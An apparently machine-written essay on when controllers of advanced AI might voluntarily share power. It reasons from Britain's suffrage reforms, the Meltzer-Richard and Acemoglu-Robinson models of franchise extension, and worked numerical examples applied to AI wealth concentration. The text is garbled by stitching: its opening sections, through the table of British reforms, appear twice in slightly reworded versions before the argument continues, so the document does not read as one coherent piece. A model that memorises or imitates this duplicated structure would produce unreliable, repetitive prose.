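# Under what conditions would those who control advanced AI voluntarily share power?

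## What sharing power means, and why the spread of the vote is the usual comparison

Political elites sometimes give some of their power to people they expect to use it against them. The best-known example is the spread of the right to vote. At the start of the nineteenth century, small elites dominated public affairs in most countries. A hundred years later, most western countries let all adult men vote, and women gained the vote soon after. In many places, revolution drove the old elites out. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) point out in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that Britain's parliament instead widened the electorate through a series of laws, with little open violence.

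The people who control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may face a similar choice. A few companies and governments have the final say over how to build and use the most capable AI systems, which may bring them far more power than they have now. These companies and governments, and the people who run them, are the AI controllers. Nobody has yet seen what such a group does with that much power, so the main evidence on whether it would give others a real say has to come from earlier elites.

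### Why an elite should resist a wider franchise

*Political exchange and the voting franchise* asks why those in power would choose to dilute it. The question is hard because the standard economic model of voting predicts that they would not. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, imagined a society in which people differ only in productivity, and therefore in earnings. The government taxes all earnings at a single rate, *t*, and divides the revenue equally among everyone. If mean income is *ȳ*, each person receives *tȳ*. Anyone who earns less than the mean therefore gets back more than they pay, at least while the tax is low, and anyone who earns more loses.

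Majority rule then gives the decision to the voter in the middle of the electorate, ranked by income. That voter does not want a tax of 100 percent, because people work less as taxes rise and there is less to hand out. Meltzer and Richard's condition for the preferred rate is

*ȳ* + *t*(d*ȳ*/d*t*) − *y*<sub>d</sub> = 0

where *y*<sub>d</sub> is the income of the decisive voter and d*ȳ*/d*t* is the change in mean income as the tax rises, a negative number. The further the decisive voter's income lies below the mean, the more lost output that voter will put up with for the sake of a bigger payment.

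A small example shows how extending the vote can make an elite poorer. In a group of ten people, one earns 100, two earn 50 and seven earn 10, so the mean is 27. The example ignores the effect of taxes on work. If only the top three can vote, the middle voter earns 50. A 10 percent tax would cost that voter 5, and an equal share of the revenue would return only 2.7, so there is no tax. Once all ten can vote, the middle voter earns 10, pays 1, receives 2.7 and supports the tax. All three original voters are then worse off, and the richest loses 7.3. In real income distributions, a few high earners also pull the mean above the median, so extending the vote to poorer people should increase redistribution.

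Lizzeri and Persico note that in other models, where parties compete by promising favours to particular voters, a wider franchise only divides the same resources among more people. On either account, an elite should spend a great deal to keep outsiders from voting, and might even fight them.

The Meltzer-Richard model has had a mixed record since. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, reports that data from US states reject its companion prediction, that greater inequality brings more redistribution. The model also leaves out public goods, such as clean city water, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid, and some explanations of the franchise start from that omission. But even if the model is wrong about government budgets, the puzzle remains as long as elites expected to lose by extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the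 Franchise?* (2000), give some grounds for that expectation. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, though a world war fell in between.

### Four things an AI controller could share

*Democratising AI* (2023) separates four things that people conflate when they talk about "democratising" AI: wider use of AI systems, wider participation in developing them, wider distribution of the profits, and wider influence over how society governs them. For the question of power, a slightly different division is more useful, based on what the controller hands over.

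A company that controls advanced AI could share income, for instance by paying every adult in a country a yearly dividend from its AI profits. It could also share access to its models, for instance by releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Both are forms of benefit-sharing, in which others receive money, services or access while the controller keeps making the decisions. People who have downloaded a model can adapt it without asking anyone, but they still get no vote on what the company builds next. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes four kinds of democratisation and concludes that open release does least for one of them, spreading influence over governance. It adds that outsiders could have a say in the decision to release a model.

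A controller could also take advice that it remains free to ignore. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic merged and lightly reworked the principles, trained a research model on them, and used one of the clauses in training a model it released. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) places the project near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 the controller decides alone, and at level 1 a public process informs its decision. At level 2 the process produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the controller vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand, and from level 3 up the controller has no veto.

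Binding control begins there, and it is the only one of the four that counts as full power-sharing, because it gives others a say that the giver cannot simply overrule. Meta, which owns Facebook, provides an example from outside AI development. Its Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues put at level 4 because the rulings are a regular part of the system. The board's opinions on Meta's general policies are only advice, which is level 1. The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters because a controller at level 3 is bound by the answer but still chooses whether to ask the question, and a controller that never asks about anything important has given up very little. At level 4 the process starts automatically when some condition arises, and at level 5 the public system also determines how and when to use such processes.

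Political scientists who study dictatorships draw a similar line. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) count a deal as power sharing only if it both divides the spoils and shifts power in a way that makes it harder for the ruler to go back on the deal. They call a deal without the second part a "pure spoils transfer". Their example is the oil-rich monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, where citizens get well-paid public jobs and in return give up political organisation. A generous AI dividend could work the same way. It might pay people as much as a power-sharing deal would, but the payer could stop it more easily.

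### What counts as voluntary

A government that extends the vote because it fears a revolt is making a choice under threat, since it could fight instead. Lizzeri and Persico describe reforms of this kind as "voluntary only in appearance". An AI company that gives a regulator the final say because the law requires it is acting under compulsion. Sharing is voluntary in the strict sense when those in control do it for gain or out of conviction, and would do it even if outsiders could not punish a refusal.

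Real motives are harder to classify. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in Britain's first Reform Act, told Parliament in 1831 that he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Taken at face value, he was acting under threat. But the argument was also useful for persuading reluctant colleagues, and Lizzeri and Persico think reformers used the danger of revolution partly as rhetoric. Companies' motives are just as hard to classify. Ovadya and colleagues argue that a firm may find democratic processes cheaper than later regulation, an antitrust break-up or a fall in its market value as the public loses trust. A firm that wants to avoid regulation or a break-up is yielding to a threat, though from a government rather than a crowd, while one that wants to protect its market value is looking after its business.

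Britain's reforms were voluntary, at least in the broad sense that includes choices made under threat. No higher authority could order Parliament to pass them, and it sometimes refused. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) notes that Parliament voted down several plans between the mid-1820s and 1831 before passing the 1832 Act, and that the 1867 reform revived proposals it had rejected less than a decade earlier.

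### The British reforms

The British record is useful because it is long and gradual. Parliament repeatedly had to decide whether to extend the vote, and records of how its members voted survive. Basu and colleagues give the share of adult men who could vote up to 1884.

| Reform | Main groups that gained the vote | Adult men with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | | 11.8% |
| 1832 | Middle-class occupiers of property | 17.4% |
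| 1867 | Householders and some lodgers in the boroughs (parliamentary towns) | 33% |
| 1884 | Householders and lodgers in the counties, on the same terms | about 55% |
| 1918 | Nearly all other men over 21; women over 30 who met a property qualification | nearly all |
| 1928 | Women over 21, on the same terms as men | nearly all |

The figures are less exact than they look. Salmon (2025), in *The 1832 Reform Act*, reports that the first reform raised the share of men who could vote from about 11 to 18 percent, adding some 314,000 electors. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, uses the voting registers and finds that at most 16.6 percent of adult men were registered across the United Kingdom in 1847, and probably nearer 15 percent, because men with property in several constituencies appear more than once. In that year up to 20.8 percent of men in England were registered,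 but only 7.5 percent in Ireland. The vote depended on property values, so the same £10 householder qualification covered 25 percent of men in the London borough of Lambeth but 9 percent in Stoke.

The later steps were larger. The 1867 Act roughly doubled the electorate of England and Wales, from one to two million men, by UK Parliament's account. Even after the 1884 Act, about 40 percent of men had no vote, according to UK Parliament's *Third Reform Act 1884*. The 1918 Act took the electorate from 8 to 21 million, including 8.5 million women, and the 1928 Act brought the number of women voters to 15 million. The First World War contributed directly to the 1918 change. To vote, men had to have lived in the country for the twelve months before an election, and UK Parliament's *Women get the vote* explains that this rule shut out large numbers of troops serving overseas.

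I think it is fair to infer from Salmon's account of 1832 that the early reforms shared less power than the percentages suggest.

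## What sharing power means, and why the spread of the vote is the usual comparison

The elites who hold power in a state sometimes give part of it to people they expect to use it against them. The best-known example is the spread of the right to vote. At the start of the nineteenth century, narrow elites dominated public affairs in most countries. A hundred years later, most western countries let all adult men vote, and women gained the vote soon after. In many places revolution drove the old elites out, but in Britain, as Lizzeri and Persico (2004) point out in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, parliament widened the electorate through a series of laws, with little open violence.

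The people who control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may face a similar choice. A few companies and governments have the final say over how to build and use the most capable AI systems, and those systems may bring them far more power than they have now. These companies and governments, and the people who run them, are the AI controllers. Nobody has yet seen how such a group acts with that much power, so the main evidence on whether it would give others a real say must come from earlier elites.

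### Why an elite should resist a wider franchise

*Political exchange and the voting franchise* asks why those in power would choose to dilute their power. The standard economic model of voting predicts that they would not. In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, Meltzer and Richard (1981) imagined a society in which people differ only in how productive they are, and so in what they earn. The government taxes all earnings at a single rate, *t*, and divides the revenue equally among everyone. If mean income is *ȳ*, each person receives *tȳ*. Anyone who earns less than the mean therefore gets back more than they pay, and anyone who earns more loses.

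Majority rule gives the decision to the voter in the middle of the electorate, ranked by income. That voter does not want a tax of 100 percent, because people work less as taxes rise and there is less to hand out. With *m* for the decisive voter's income, Meltzer and Richard's condition for the preferred rate is

*ȳ* + *t* (d*ȳ*/d*t*) − *m* = 0

where d*ȳ*/d*t* is the change in mean income as the tax rises, a negative number. The further the decisive voter's income lies below the mean, the more lost output that voter will put up with for the sake of a bigger payment.

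Extending the vote can make an elite poorer. Suppose one person earns 100, two earn 50 and seven earn 10, so the mean is 27, and taxes don't affect how much anyone works. If only the top three can vote, the middle voter earns 50. A 10 percent tax, with the revenue shared equally among all ten, would cost that voter 5 and return 2.7, so the tax is rejected. Once all ten can vote, the middle voter earns 10, pays 1, receives 2.7 and supports the tax. All three original voters are then worse off, and the richest loses 7.3. In real income distributions, a few high earners also pull the mean above the median, so extending the vote to poorer people should increase redistribution.

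In other models, too, an elite has reason to oppose extending the vote. Lizzeri and Persico note that when parties compete by promising favours to particular voters, a wider franchise only divides a fixed amount among more people. An elite that reasoned this way ought to spend a great deal to keep others from voting, and might even fight them.

The Meltzer-Richard model has had a mixed record since. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, reports that data from US states reject its companion prediction, that greater inequality brings more redistribution. The model also leaves out public goods, such as clean city water, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid, and some explanations of the franchise start from that omission. But the puzzle remains as long as elites expected to lose, even if the model is wrong about government budgets. Acemoglu and Robinson,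 in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), give some grounds for that expectation, reporting that British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, though that period included a world war.

### What an AI controller could share

*Democratising AI* (2023) separates four meanings that people conflate when they talk about "democratising" AI: wider use of AI systems, wider participation in developing them, wider distribution of the profits, and wider influence over how society governs them. For the question of power, it is more useful to ask what the controller hands over, which could be income, access to its models, a chance to give advice, or binding control.

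A company that paid every adult in a country a yearly dividend out of its AI profits would be sharing income. A company shares access when it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Both are forms of benefit-sharing, in which others receive money, services or access while the controller keeps making the decisions. Anyone who downloads a model can adapt it without asking, which gives them some independence, but they get no vote on what the company builds next. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes four kinds of democratisation and concludes that open release does least for the kind that spreads influence over governance. It adds that outsiders could have a say in the decision to release a model.

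Advice is a step closer to power, but the controller remains free to ignore it. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic merged and lightly reworked the principles, trained a research model on them, and used one of the principles in training a model it released. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) places the project near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 the controller decides alone, and at level 1 a public process informs the decision. At level 2 the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the controller amends or vetoes it by a procedure the controller set beforehand. From level 3 up, the controller has no veto.

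On the scale used by Ovadya and colleagues, binding control begins at level 3. Only binding control is power-sharing in full, because it gives others a say in decisions that the giver cannot overrule. An example from outside AI development is the Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook. Ovadya and colleagues put the board's binding rulings on individual posts at level 4, although the board was not designed to represent the public. Its opinions on Meta's general policies are only advisory, which puts them at level 1. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters because a controller at level 3 must accept the answer but still chooses whether to ask the question, and one that never asks about anything important has given up very little. At level 4 the process starts automatically when some condition arises, and at level 5 the public system also determines how and when to use such processes.

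Political scientists who study dictatorships make a similar distinction. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that a ruler shares power only if the deal both divides the spoils and shifts power so that going back on the deal would hurt the ruler. They call a deal without that shift a "pure spoils transfer". Their example is the oil-rich states of the Arabian Peninsula, where citizens get well-paid public jobs and in return give up political organisation. A generous AI dividend could work the same way. Even if it paid people as much as a power-sharing deal would, it could leave them with far less protection if the payer changed its mind.

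### What counts as voluntary

A government that widens the franchise because it fears a revolt is making a choice, since it could fight instead, but it is choosing under threat. Lizzeri and Persico describe such reforms as "voluntary only in appearance". An AI company that gives a regulator the final say because a statute requires it is acting under compulsion. Sharing is voluntary in the strict sense when the controller does it for gain or out of conviction, and would do it even if outsiders could not punish a refusal.

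Real motives are harder to sort. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in Britain's first Reform Act, told Parliament in 1831 that he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Taken at face value, this means he was acting under threat. But the argument was also useful for persuading reluctant colleagues, and Lizzeri and Persico stress how much contemporaries used the danger of revolution as rhetoric. Companies' motives are also hard to sort. Ovadya and colleagues argue that a firm may find democratic processes cheaper than later regulation, an antitrust break-up or a fall in its market value as the public loses trust. A firm that shares power to head off a regulator is yielding to a threat, though from a government rather than a crowd, while a firm that does so because it is worried about its customers is looking after its business.

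Britain's reforms were voluntary, at least in the broad sense that includes choices made under threat. No higher authority could order Parliament to act, and it refused more than once. Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022) note in *Democratizing from Within* that Parliament voted down several plans between the mid-1820s and 1831 before passing the 1832 Act, and that the 1867 reform completed projects Parliament had rejected less than a decade earlier.

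### The British reforms

Britain is a useful case because it extended the vote gradually over a long period, and because records survive of how individual members of parliament (MPs) voted on extending it. The percentages below, up to 1884, come from Basu and colleagues.

| Reform | Main groups that gained the vote | Adult men with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | | 11.8% |
| 1832 | Middle-class occupiers of property | 17.4% |
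| 1867 | Householders and some lodgers in the boroughs (parliamentary towns) | 33% |
| 1884 | Householders and lodgers in the counties, on the same terms | about 55% |
| 1918 | Nearly all other men over 21; women over 30 who met a property qualification | nearly all |
| 1928 | Women over 21, on the same terms as men | nearly all |

The figures are less exact than they look. Salmon (2025), in *The 1832 Reform Act*, estimates that the first reform raised the share from about 11 to 18 percent, adding some 314,000 electors. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, finds that at most 16.6 percent of adult men across the United Kingdom were registered in 1847. The true share was probably nearer 15 percent, because men with property in several constituencies were counted more than once. Registration also varied widely within the United Kingdom that year, from up to 20.8 percent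 of men in England to only 7.5 percent in Ireland. Because the vote mostly depended on property values, the same rule could have very different effects in different places. The £10 householder qualification covered up to 25 percent of men in the London borough of Lambeth but 9 percent in Stoke.

The later steps were larger. The 1867 Act roughly doubled the electorate of England and Wales, from one to two million men, by UK Parliament's account. Even after 1884, about 40 percent of men had no vote, according to UK Parliament's *Third Reform Act 1884*. The 1918 Act then took the electorate from 8 to 21 million, including 8.5 million women, and the 1928 Act brought the number of women voters to 15 million. The First World War contributed directly to the 1918 change. UK Parliament's *Women get the vote* explains that men could vote only if they had lived in the country for the twelve months before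 an election, which shut out large numbers of troops who had been serving overseas.

The first reform shared less power than the percentages suggest. Salmon reports that for every three new borough electors in 1832, at least one existing voter lost the right to vote, and in Maldon the electorate fell from over 3,000 to 716. The Act gave 63 MPs to fast-growing industrial towns, but it also gave 62 extra MPs to the English counties, where landowners were strongest. Many of the new county voters were tenant farmers, who had to vote in public until 1872. The sociologist D. C. Moore argued that they overwhelmingly voted as their landlords did, willingly or not. If he was right, landlords could in effect overrule those votes, and this part of the Act did not share power in the full sense.

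### The rival explanations, and two limits of the comparison

Scholars disagree about why Parliament kept widening the electorate. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites did it to prevent revolution. Lizzeri and Persico argue that a larger electorate makes politicians supply things the elite itself wants, such as drains and clean water, instead of favours for a few voters. A third explanation is that one part of an elite brings in outsiders to gain an advantage over another part, as when Liberal MPs expected new voters to support them. Another view is that rulers share power from a position of strength, while they still expect to do well afterwards. Some elites may also have shared power because their values changed and they came to think it was right. These explanations are compatible. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changed values and rivalry within the elite probably contributed, especially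 to votes for women, and Lizzeri and Persico offer their explanation as a complement to the threat of revolution.

In late 2026 the AI controllers are the executives, boards and main owners of a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, together with the governments that can regulate those companies or take them over, above all the United States and China. Two differences could invalidate the comparison between them and Britain's old elite. First, that elite needed other people to work in its fields and factories and to fight its wars, and AI may end that need. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what might follow the first artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), describes a project that could automate more than 99 percent of the economy and rapidly build its own army. Forethought calls this speculative,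 and it would take very fast and concentrated progress, but handing power back would then be the project's own choice. Second, Parliament could admit new voters to an institution that already governed the country, while those who control an AI company or model have no comparable institution to open up. Forethought observes that company boards and shareholder votes vary from firm to firm and were not designed to govern political power, and nobody has tested them in that role. A company is also subject to a government with far more force, so it may lose control of its models before it decides whether to share that control.

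## The view that elites share power only under threat

The threat explanation has to account for why elites who feared a revolution extended the vote instead of paying people not to revolt. Payments would have cost them less than giving the majority a permanent say over taxes, and they could have kept the right to make decisions. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that payments prevent a revolt only if people believe the payments will continue. A movement strong enough to threaten the government this year may fall apart next year, and the elite would then have no reason to keep paying. People who have the vote can go on setting taxes after their movement has dissolved.

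*Our Argument*, a chapter of the two economists' 2006 book, distinguishes two kinds of power that this answer depends on. De facto power is what a group can do to others by force, and de jure power is what political institutions give it, such as the right to govern after winning an election. When a threatened elite extends the vote, it turns the crowd's de facto power, which may not last, into de jure power, which usually lasts longer.

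### How the model works

The model has a poor majority and a rich elite, and everyone within each group is identical. The elite starts with all the political power. Each person owns some assets (land, machines and skills combined) and earns income in proportion to them. The values in the right-hand column are illustrative and do not come from Acemoglu and Robinson.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
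|---|---|---|
| λ | Share of the population who are poor | 0.8 |
| *h*<sup>p</sup> | Assets of one poor person | 1 |
| *h*<sup>r</sup> | Assets of one rich person | 16 |
| *H* | Total assets, counting the whole population as 1 | 4 |
| *A* | Income per unit of assets in work the government can tax | 1 |
| *B* | Income per unit of assets in work it cannot tax | 0.8 |
| β | Weight on next period's income, relative to this period's | 0.9 |
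| μ | Share of wealth that survives a revolution, when one is possible | 0.3 |
| *q* | Chance, in any period, that a revolution is possible | varies |

The value of *B* limits how much anyone can tax the rich. If the government took more than (*A* − *B*)/*A* of income, which is 20 percent here, people would earn more by moving their assets into work it cannot tax, and it would collect nothing. The government shares what it collects equally among everyone.

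At the start of each period, everyone learns whether a revolution is possible, which it is with probability *q*. Otherwise a revolution would destroy all the wealth, so nobody attempts one. The elite then either extends the vote to everyone or keeps power and chooses a tax rate, and the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the poor with all the surviving wealth. If the elite has extended the vote, it cannot take it back in this model, so the poor majority taxes at the 20 percent ceiling from then on.

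Each person's income per period is then as follows.

| Situation | Poor person | Rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rules and pays no transfers | *Ah*<sup>p</sup> = 1 | *Ah*<sup>r</sup> = 16 |
| After a revolution | μ*AH*/λ = 1.5 | 0 |
| Democracy | *Bh*<sup>p</sup> + (*A* − *B*)*H* = 1.6 | *Bh*<sup>r</sup> + (*A* − *B*)*H* = 13.6 |

The elite pays nothing when there is no threat of revolution. When there is a threat, paying nothing would lead the poor to revolt, because they would get 1.5 from a revolution and only 1 without it. Extending the vote would prevent this by giving them 1.6. Democracy costs each rich person 2.4 per period, far less than the full 16 they would lose in a revolution.

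The elite would do better still if it could keep power and pay transfers only while the threat lasted. At the 20 percent ceiling, a poor person pays 0.2 in tax and receives 0.8, a net gain of 0.6, which brings their income to the same 1.6 as in democracy. But the poor know that in the next quiet period the elite will set the tax back to zero and their income will return to 1. Averaged over the future, with later periods counting for less, a poor person who accepts this deal expects

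1 + 0.6 × [1 − β(1 − *q*)]

per period. The expression in square brackets is the combined weight of all the periods with a threat, including the present one. If a threat arises in one period out of ten, the average comes to 1.11, and if it arises in half of them, 1.33. Both fall short of the 1.5 that a revolution offers. Transfers alone can prevent revolt only if the threat is present in at least 81 percent of periods.

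So an elite that is willing to pay the poor may still be unable to prevent unrest, because it cannot make a believable promise to keep paying. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable by letting them set the tax themselves.

These figures are based on the assumption that people respond only to the current situation and ignore the elite's record. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider the case where the poor can punish an elite for breaking its word. The elite then has a reason to keep paying in quiet periods, and transfers suffice at somewhat lower values of *q*. Transfers still fail when threats are rare, because an elite that expects a long quiet period gains more by stopping the payments and then conceding the vote when the next threat comes.

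### Why a constant threat makes the vote less necessary

In this model, a better-organised majority is less likely to win the right to vote, because a movement that can threaten revolt nearly every year can also enforce payment nearly every year. In the example, if the threat is present in 90 percent of periods, the elite can keep power by taxing itself at about 18 percent in those periods. The poor then receive almost as much as they would in a democracy, but have no say in the decision.

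Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Britain and France extended the franchise while the German elite created a welfare state instead. In the late nineteenth century Germany had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement, while Britain and France had no strong socialist parties. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who introduced the welfare state, hoped to avoid revolution and reconcile workers to the state. Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after its armies collapsed and a much more severe threat of revolution followed. In the model, a more dangerous revolt (a higher μ) can make the vote necessary where transfers used to be enough.

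The comparison depends on what counts as democracy. From 1870 all German men over 25 could vote, so Germany had a broader franchise than Britain even after Britain's 1884 reform. Acemoglu and Robinson count imperial Germany as undemocratic because its parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and because landlords controlled voting in the countryside. That seems right if the question is who held power, but it means that the German elite had granted the vote while keeping most of the power it is supposed to transfer.

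Transfers can also remove the threat permanently if they give the poor assets that grow. In response to the danger of communist revolution, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its farmland between 1949 and 1953. Neither became a democracy until much later. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that early redistribution kept both countries fairly equal, so revolt never became attractive enough to force political reform.

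### The correction

Under Proposition 1 of the 2000 paper, the elite pays transfers whenever a threat arises if *q* is above a critical value (0.81 in the example). The proposition's second half, that the elite extends the vote at the first threat if *q* is below that value, is wrong, and Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction in 2017.

The mistake concerns what the poor expect if the elite puts off reform. If everyone believes that the elite will extend the vote whenever a threat arises, then the poor expect an elite that pays transfers this time to extend the vote at the next threat. If threats are fairly common, the wait is short and the poor would rather accept the money than revolt, so the elite gains by delaying. But if the elite always delays, the poor stop expecting the vote, and the transfers are no longer enough to prevent a revolt.

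Always extending the vote is therefore not stable, and neither is always delaying it. According to Broadstreet's *A Bit More about Theory in Historical Political Economy*, the elite instead extends the vote with some probability, and there is some chance of revolution. In the worked example, this happens when *q* is between about 0.31 and 0.81.

| How often the threat arises (*q*) | Chance that the elite extends the vote when it does | Chance of revolt if the elite offers only transfers |
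|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 0.6% |

Below 0.31, the original result holds and the elite extends the vote at once. Acemoglu (2026) teaches the corrected version in his lecture slides, *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*. His version has the same three zones, but they depend on how destructive a revolution would be.

In the original model, the elite gives the vote either to everyone or to nobody. Dower, Finkel and colleagues had already built a version in which the elite chooses how much representation to grant. They used it to study the local assemblies that Russia created in 1864, where peasants' share of the seats varied by district. In that version, the elite grants less representation the more often the majority can threaten unrest. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment by the same group, shows that the amount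 granted closely follows the probability of extending the vote in the corrected model.

The main ideas therefore hold. Promises of money fail when the threat is rare, and power-sharing becomes less likely as the threat becomes more frequent, although the change happens gradually rather than suddenly, as in the original. But an elite with a way to prevent revolution will not always use it. Over a wide range of conditions, it will sometimes gamble on a smaller concession and lose everything. The theory is now less tidy but fits the historical record better, since many old elites held out until revolution removed them.

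### Britain's reforms as evidence

Acemoglu and Robinson base their historical case largely on timing. The 1832 Act followed two decades of unrest, from the Luddite riots of 1811–16 to the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines. In the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the country was calm and most MPs saw no need. By 1867 a sharp downturn had caused hardship, campaigners had founded two national reform organisations, and crowds had rioted in London's Hyde Park. Parliament then passed a larger reform than the one it had rejected the year before.

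Sweden is a clearer comparison because the same proposal failed and then succeeded within about a year. In 1917 a coalition of Liberals and Social Democrats proposed full male suffrage, and Conservatives in parliament defeated it. The Conservatives accepted it in November 1918, amid revolution in Russia and Germany and workers' protests at home.

The timing of British reform is less convincing evidence for this view than it first appears. Most of the unrest before 1832 brought no reform. At Peterloo in 1819, the authorities sent cavalry into a crowd demanding parliamentary reform. The Chartists, who campaigned for universal male suffrage in the 1830s and 1840s, led the largest working-class movement of the century, but Parliament did not extend the vote again until long after it had faded. The model is consistent with this if the elite thought it could defeat those movements, but in that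 case unrest alone does not predict reform.

The best-known evidence of motive is Earl Grey's remark about preventing revolution, which Acemoglu and Robinson date to 1831, when the government introduced its reform bill. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2017) uses the parliamentary record to show that Grey made the remark on 22 November 1830, in his first speech as prime minister and before there was a bill. His words were "to prevent the necessity for revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson also joined the remark to a sentence from another occasion, in which Grey declared himself firmly against universal suffrage.

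Osborne argues that Grey used "revolution" to mean a wholesale change in the electoral system, not an uprising. On this reading, Grey wanted a modest reform that would satisfy the public and make universal suffrage unnecessary. The speech partly supports both readings. Grey contrasted "revolution" with "reform" as two things the country might expect, which favours Osborne. But he also wanted to avoid "sudden change and violent disturbance", and thought public confidence in Parliament was essential to the country's safety.

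Grey was reforming under pressure, but not quite in the way Acemoglu and Robinson's original model describes. In the model, the elite keeps the peace by giving the poor majority control over taxes. Grey gave the vote to middle-class property owners and meant to stop there. A reform that leaves the poor in a minority has no value as a commitment in the model, though Acemoglu and Robinson note that one could add a middle class to allow for gradual extensions of the vote.

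A more natural explanation is that the 1832 reform split the opposition. The *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, complained of this in November 1831, in an article that Osborne reproduces. It compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty people a sovereign each. Instead of paying everyone a quarter of the debt, he pays the five most influential in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. A reform like that works by making revolt harder, so it doesn't depend on the poor believing any promise.

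Grey had other reasons too. He told the House of Lords in October 1831 that he had voted for parliamentary reform as far back as 1786, according to Hansard's *Parliamentary Reform Bill for England*. That was before the French Revolution, so fear of a repeat cannot have been his original motive. Brock's *The Great Reform Act (1832)* quotes him saying in the same speech that he also wanted to make the nation content and win the support of respectable, wealthy and educated people for later governments.

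The last stage of the struggle also combined popular pressure with pressure from within the elite. Riots broke out when the Lords rejected the second version of the bill in October 1831. The Lords passed the final version in June 1832, by 106 votes to 22, after the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the bill's opponents. Many lords may have given way because they were about to lose control of their chamber.

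Lizzeri and Persico accept that the possibility of violence helped bring about reform in Britain, but doubt that it was serious enough by itself to persuade the elite. Their doubt seems fair, given Grey's speeches and the Chartists' failure. The theory may also apply to fewer countries than its examples suggest. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) finds that deliberate choice, whether from fear or another motive, may help explain at most about a third of democratisations since 1800.

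### What the model assumes away

Revolutions in the model never fail. If a revolt in the example had a one-in-three chance of failing, and failure left the rebels with nothing, its expected return would fall from 1.5 to 1 per period. That is no better than doing nothing, so the threat would disappear.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the victors can deny a share to people who stayed at home, which gives everyone a reason to join. Real rebels usually risk their lives for benefits that will also go to those who took no part, and many people will stay at home if they expect others to do the same. The model leaves out this problem as well as the previous one, and both make a revolution harder to start than the figures imply.

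The 2000 paper's most important omission is repression. Acemoglu adds it in the later version, where the elite can prevent a revolt by repression that destroys a share κ of everyone's income in that period. In the worked example, democracy costs a rich person 15 percent of income in every period. Repression costs more, but only in the periods when the elite needs it, so it is most attractive when threats are rare. With a threat in one period out of ten, the elite would choose repression over democracy unless repression destroyed more than about 79 percent of income each time. With a threat in three periods out of ten, that limit falls to about 41 percent.

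A rare threat makes promises of future transfers hard to believe, which is supposed to force the elite to extend the vote. But it also means the elite would seldom need to use repression, which makes repression a more attractive alternative and weakens the original argument considerably. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only when repression is costly and inequality is moderate. If inequality is very low, the poor have too little to gain from revolt, while the rich have too much to lose from democracy if it is very high.

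Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) argue in *Democratization or Repression?* that people may take a small concession from an elite as a sign of weakness and demand more. An elite that expects this will either repress them or give way completely.

### Applying the model to AI

When the model is applied to AI, the "rich" are those who control AI and the "poor" are everyone else. The elite in this model already earns its income without anyone else's labour, so people cannot win the vote by striking, and automation would not by itself change the result. The result depends on how AI affects the amount of wealth at stake, the share of it that rebels could capture, and how often people could organise a revolt.

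Without transfers, people outside the elite gain from revolt only if μ is greater than λ*h*<sup>p</sup>/*H*, a threshold of 0.2 in the original example. Suppose AI makes the elite ten times richer and leaves everyone else where they were. Each member of the elite then has assets of 160, total assets rise from 4 to 32.8, and the threshold falls to about 0.024. Everyone else would then have reason to revolt even if the fighting destroyed 97 percent of all wealth. If AI instead raised everyone's assets tenfold, the threshold would stay at 0.2.

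AI could also reduce μ. Rebels who captured a data centre would gain little if its owners had already deleted the models, or if nobody else knew how to run them. Stronger defences would have a similar effect, because more property would be destroyed before anyone could seize it. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI reduces μ faster than it increases the elite's wealth. These are the possibilities if the elite becomes ten times richer.

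| Share of wealth that survives (μ) | Poor person's income after revolt | What the elite does when threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.82 | Nothing, because revolt does not pay |
| 0.05 | 2.05 | Pays transfers, if threats arise in at least 7% of periods |
| 0.15 | 6.15 | Pays transfers, if threats arise in at least 79% of periods |
| 0.30 | 12.30 | Cannot prevent revolt, even by extending the vote |

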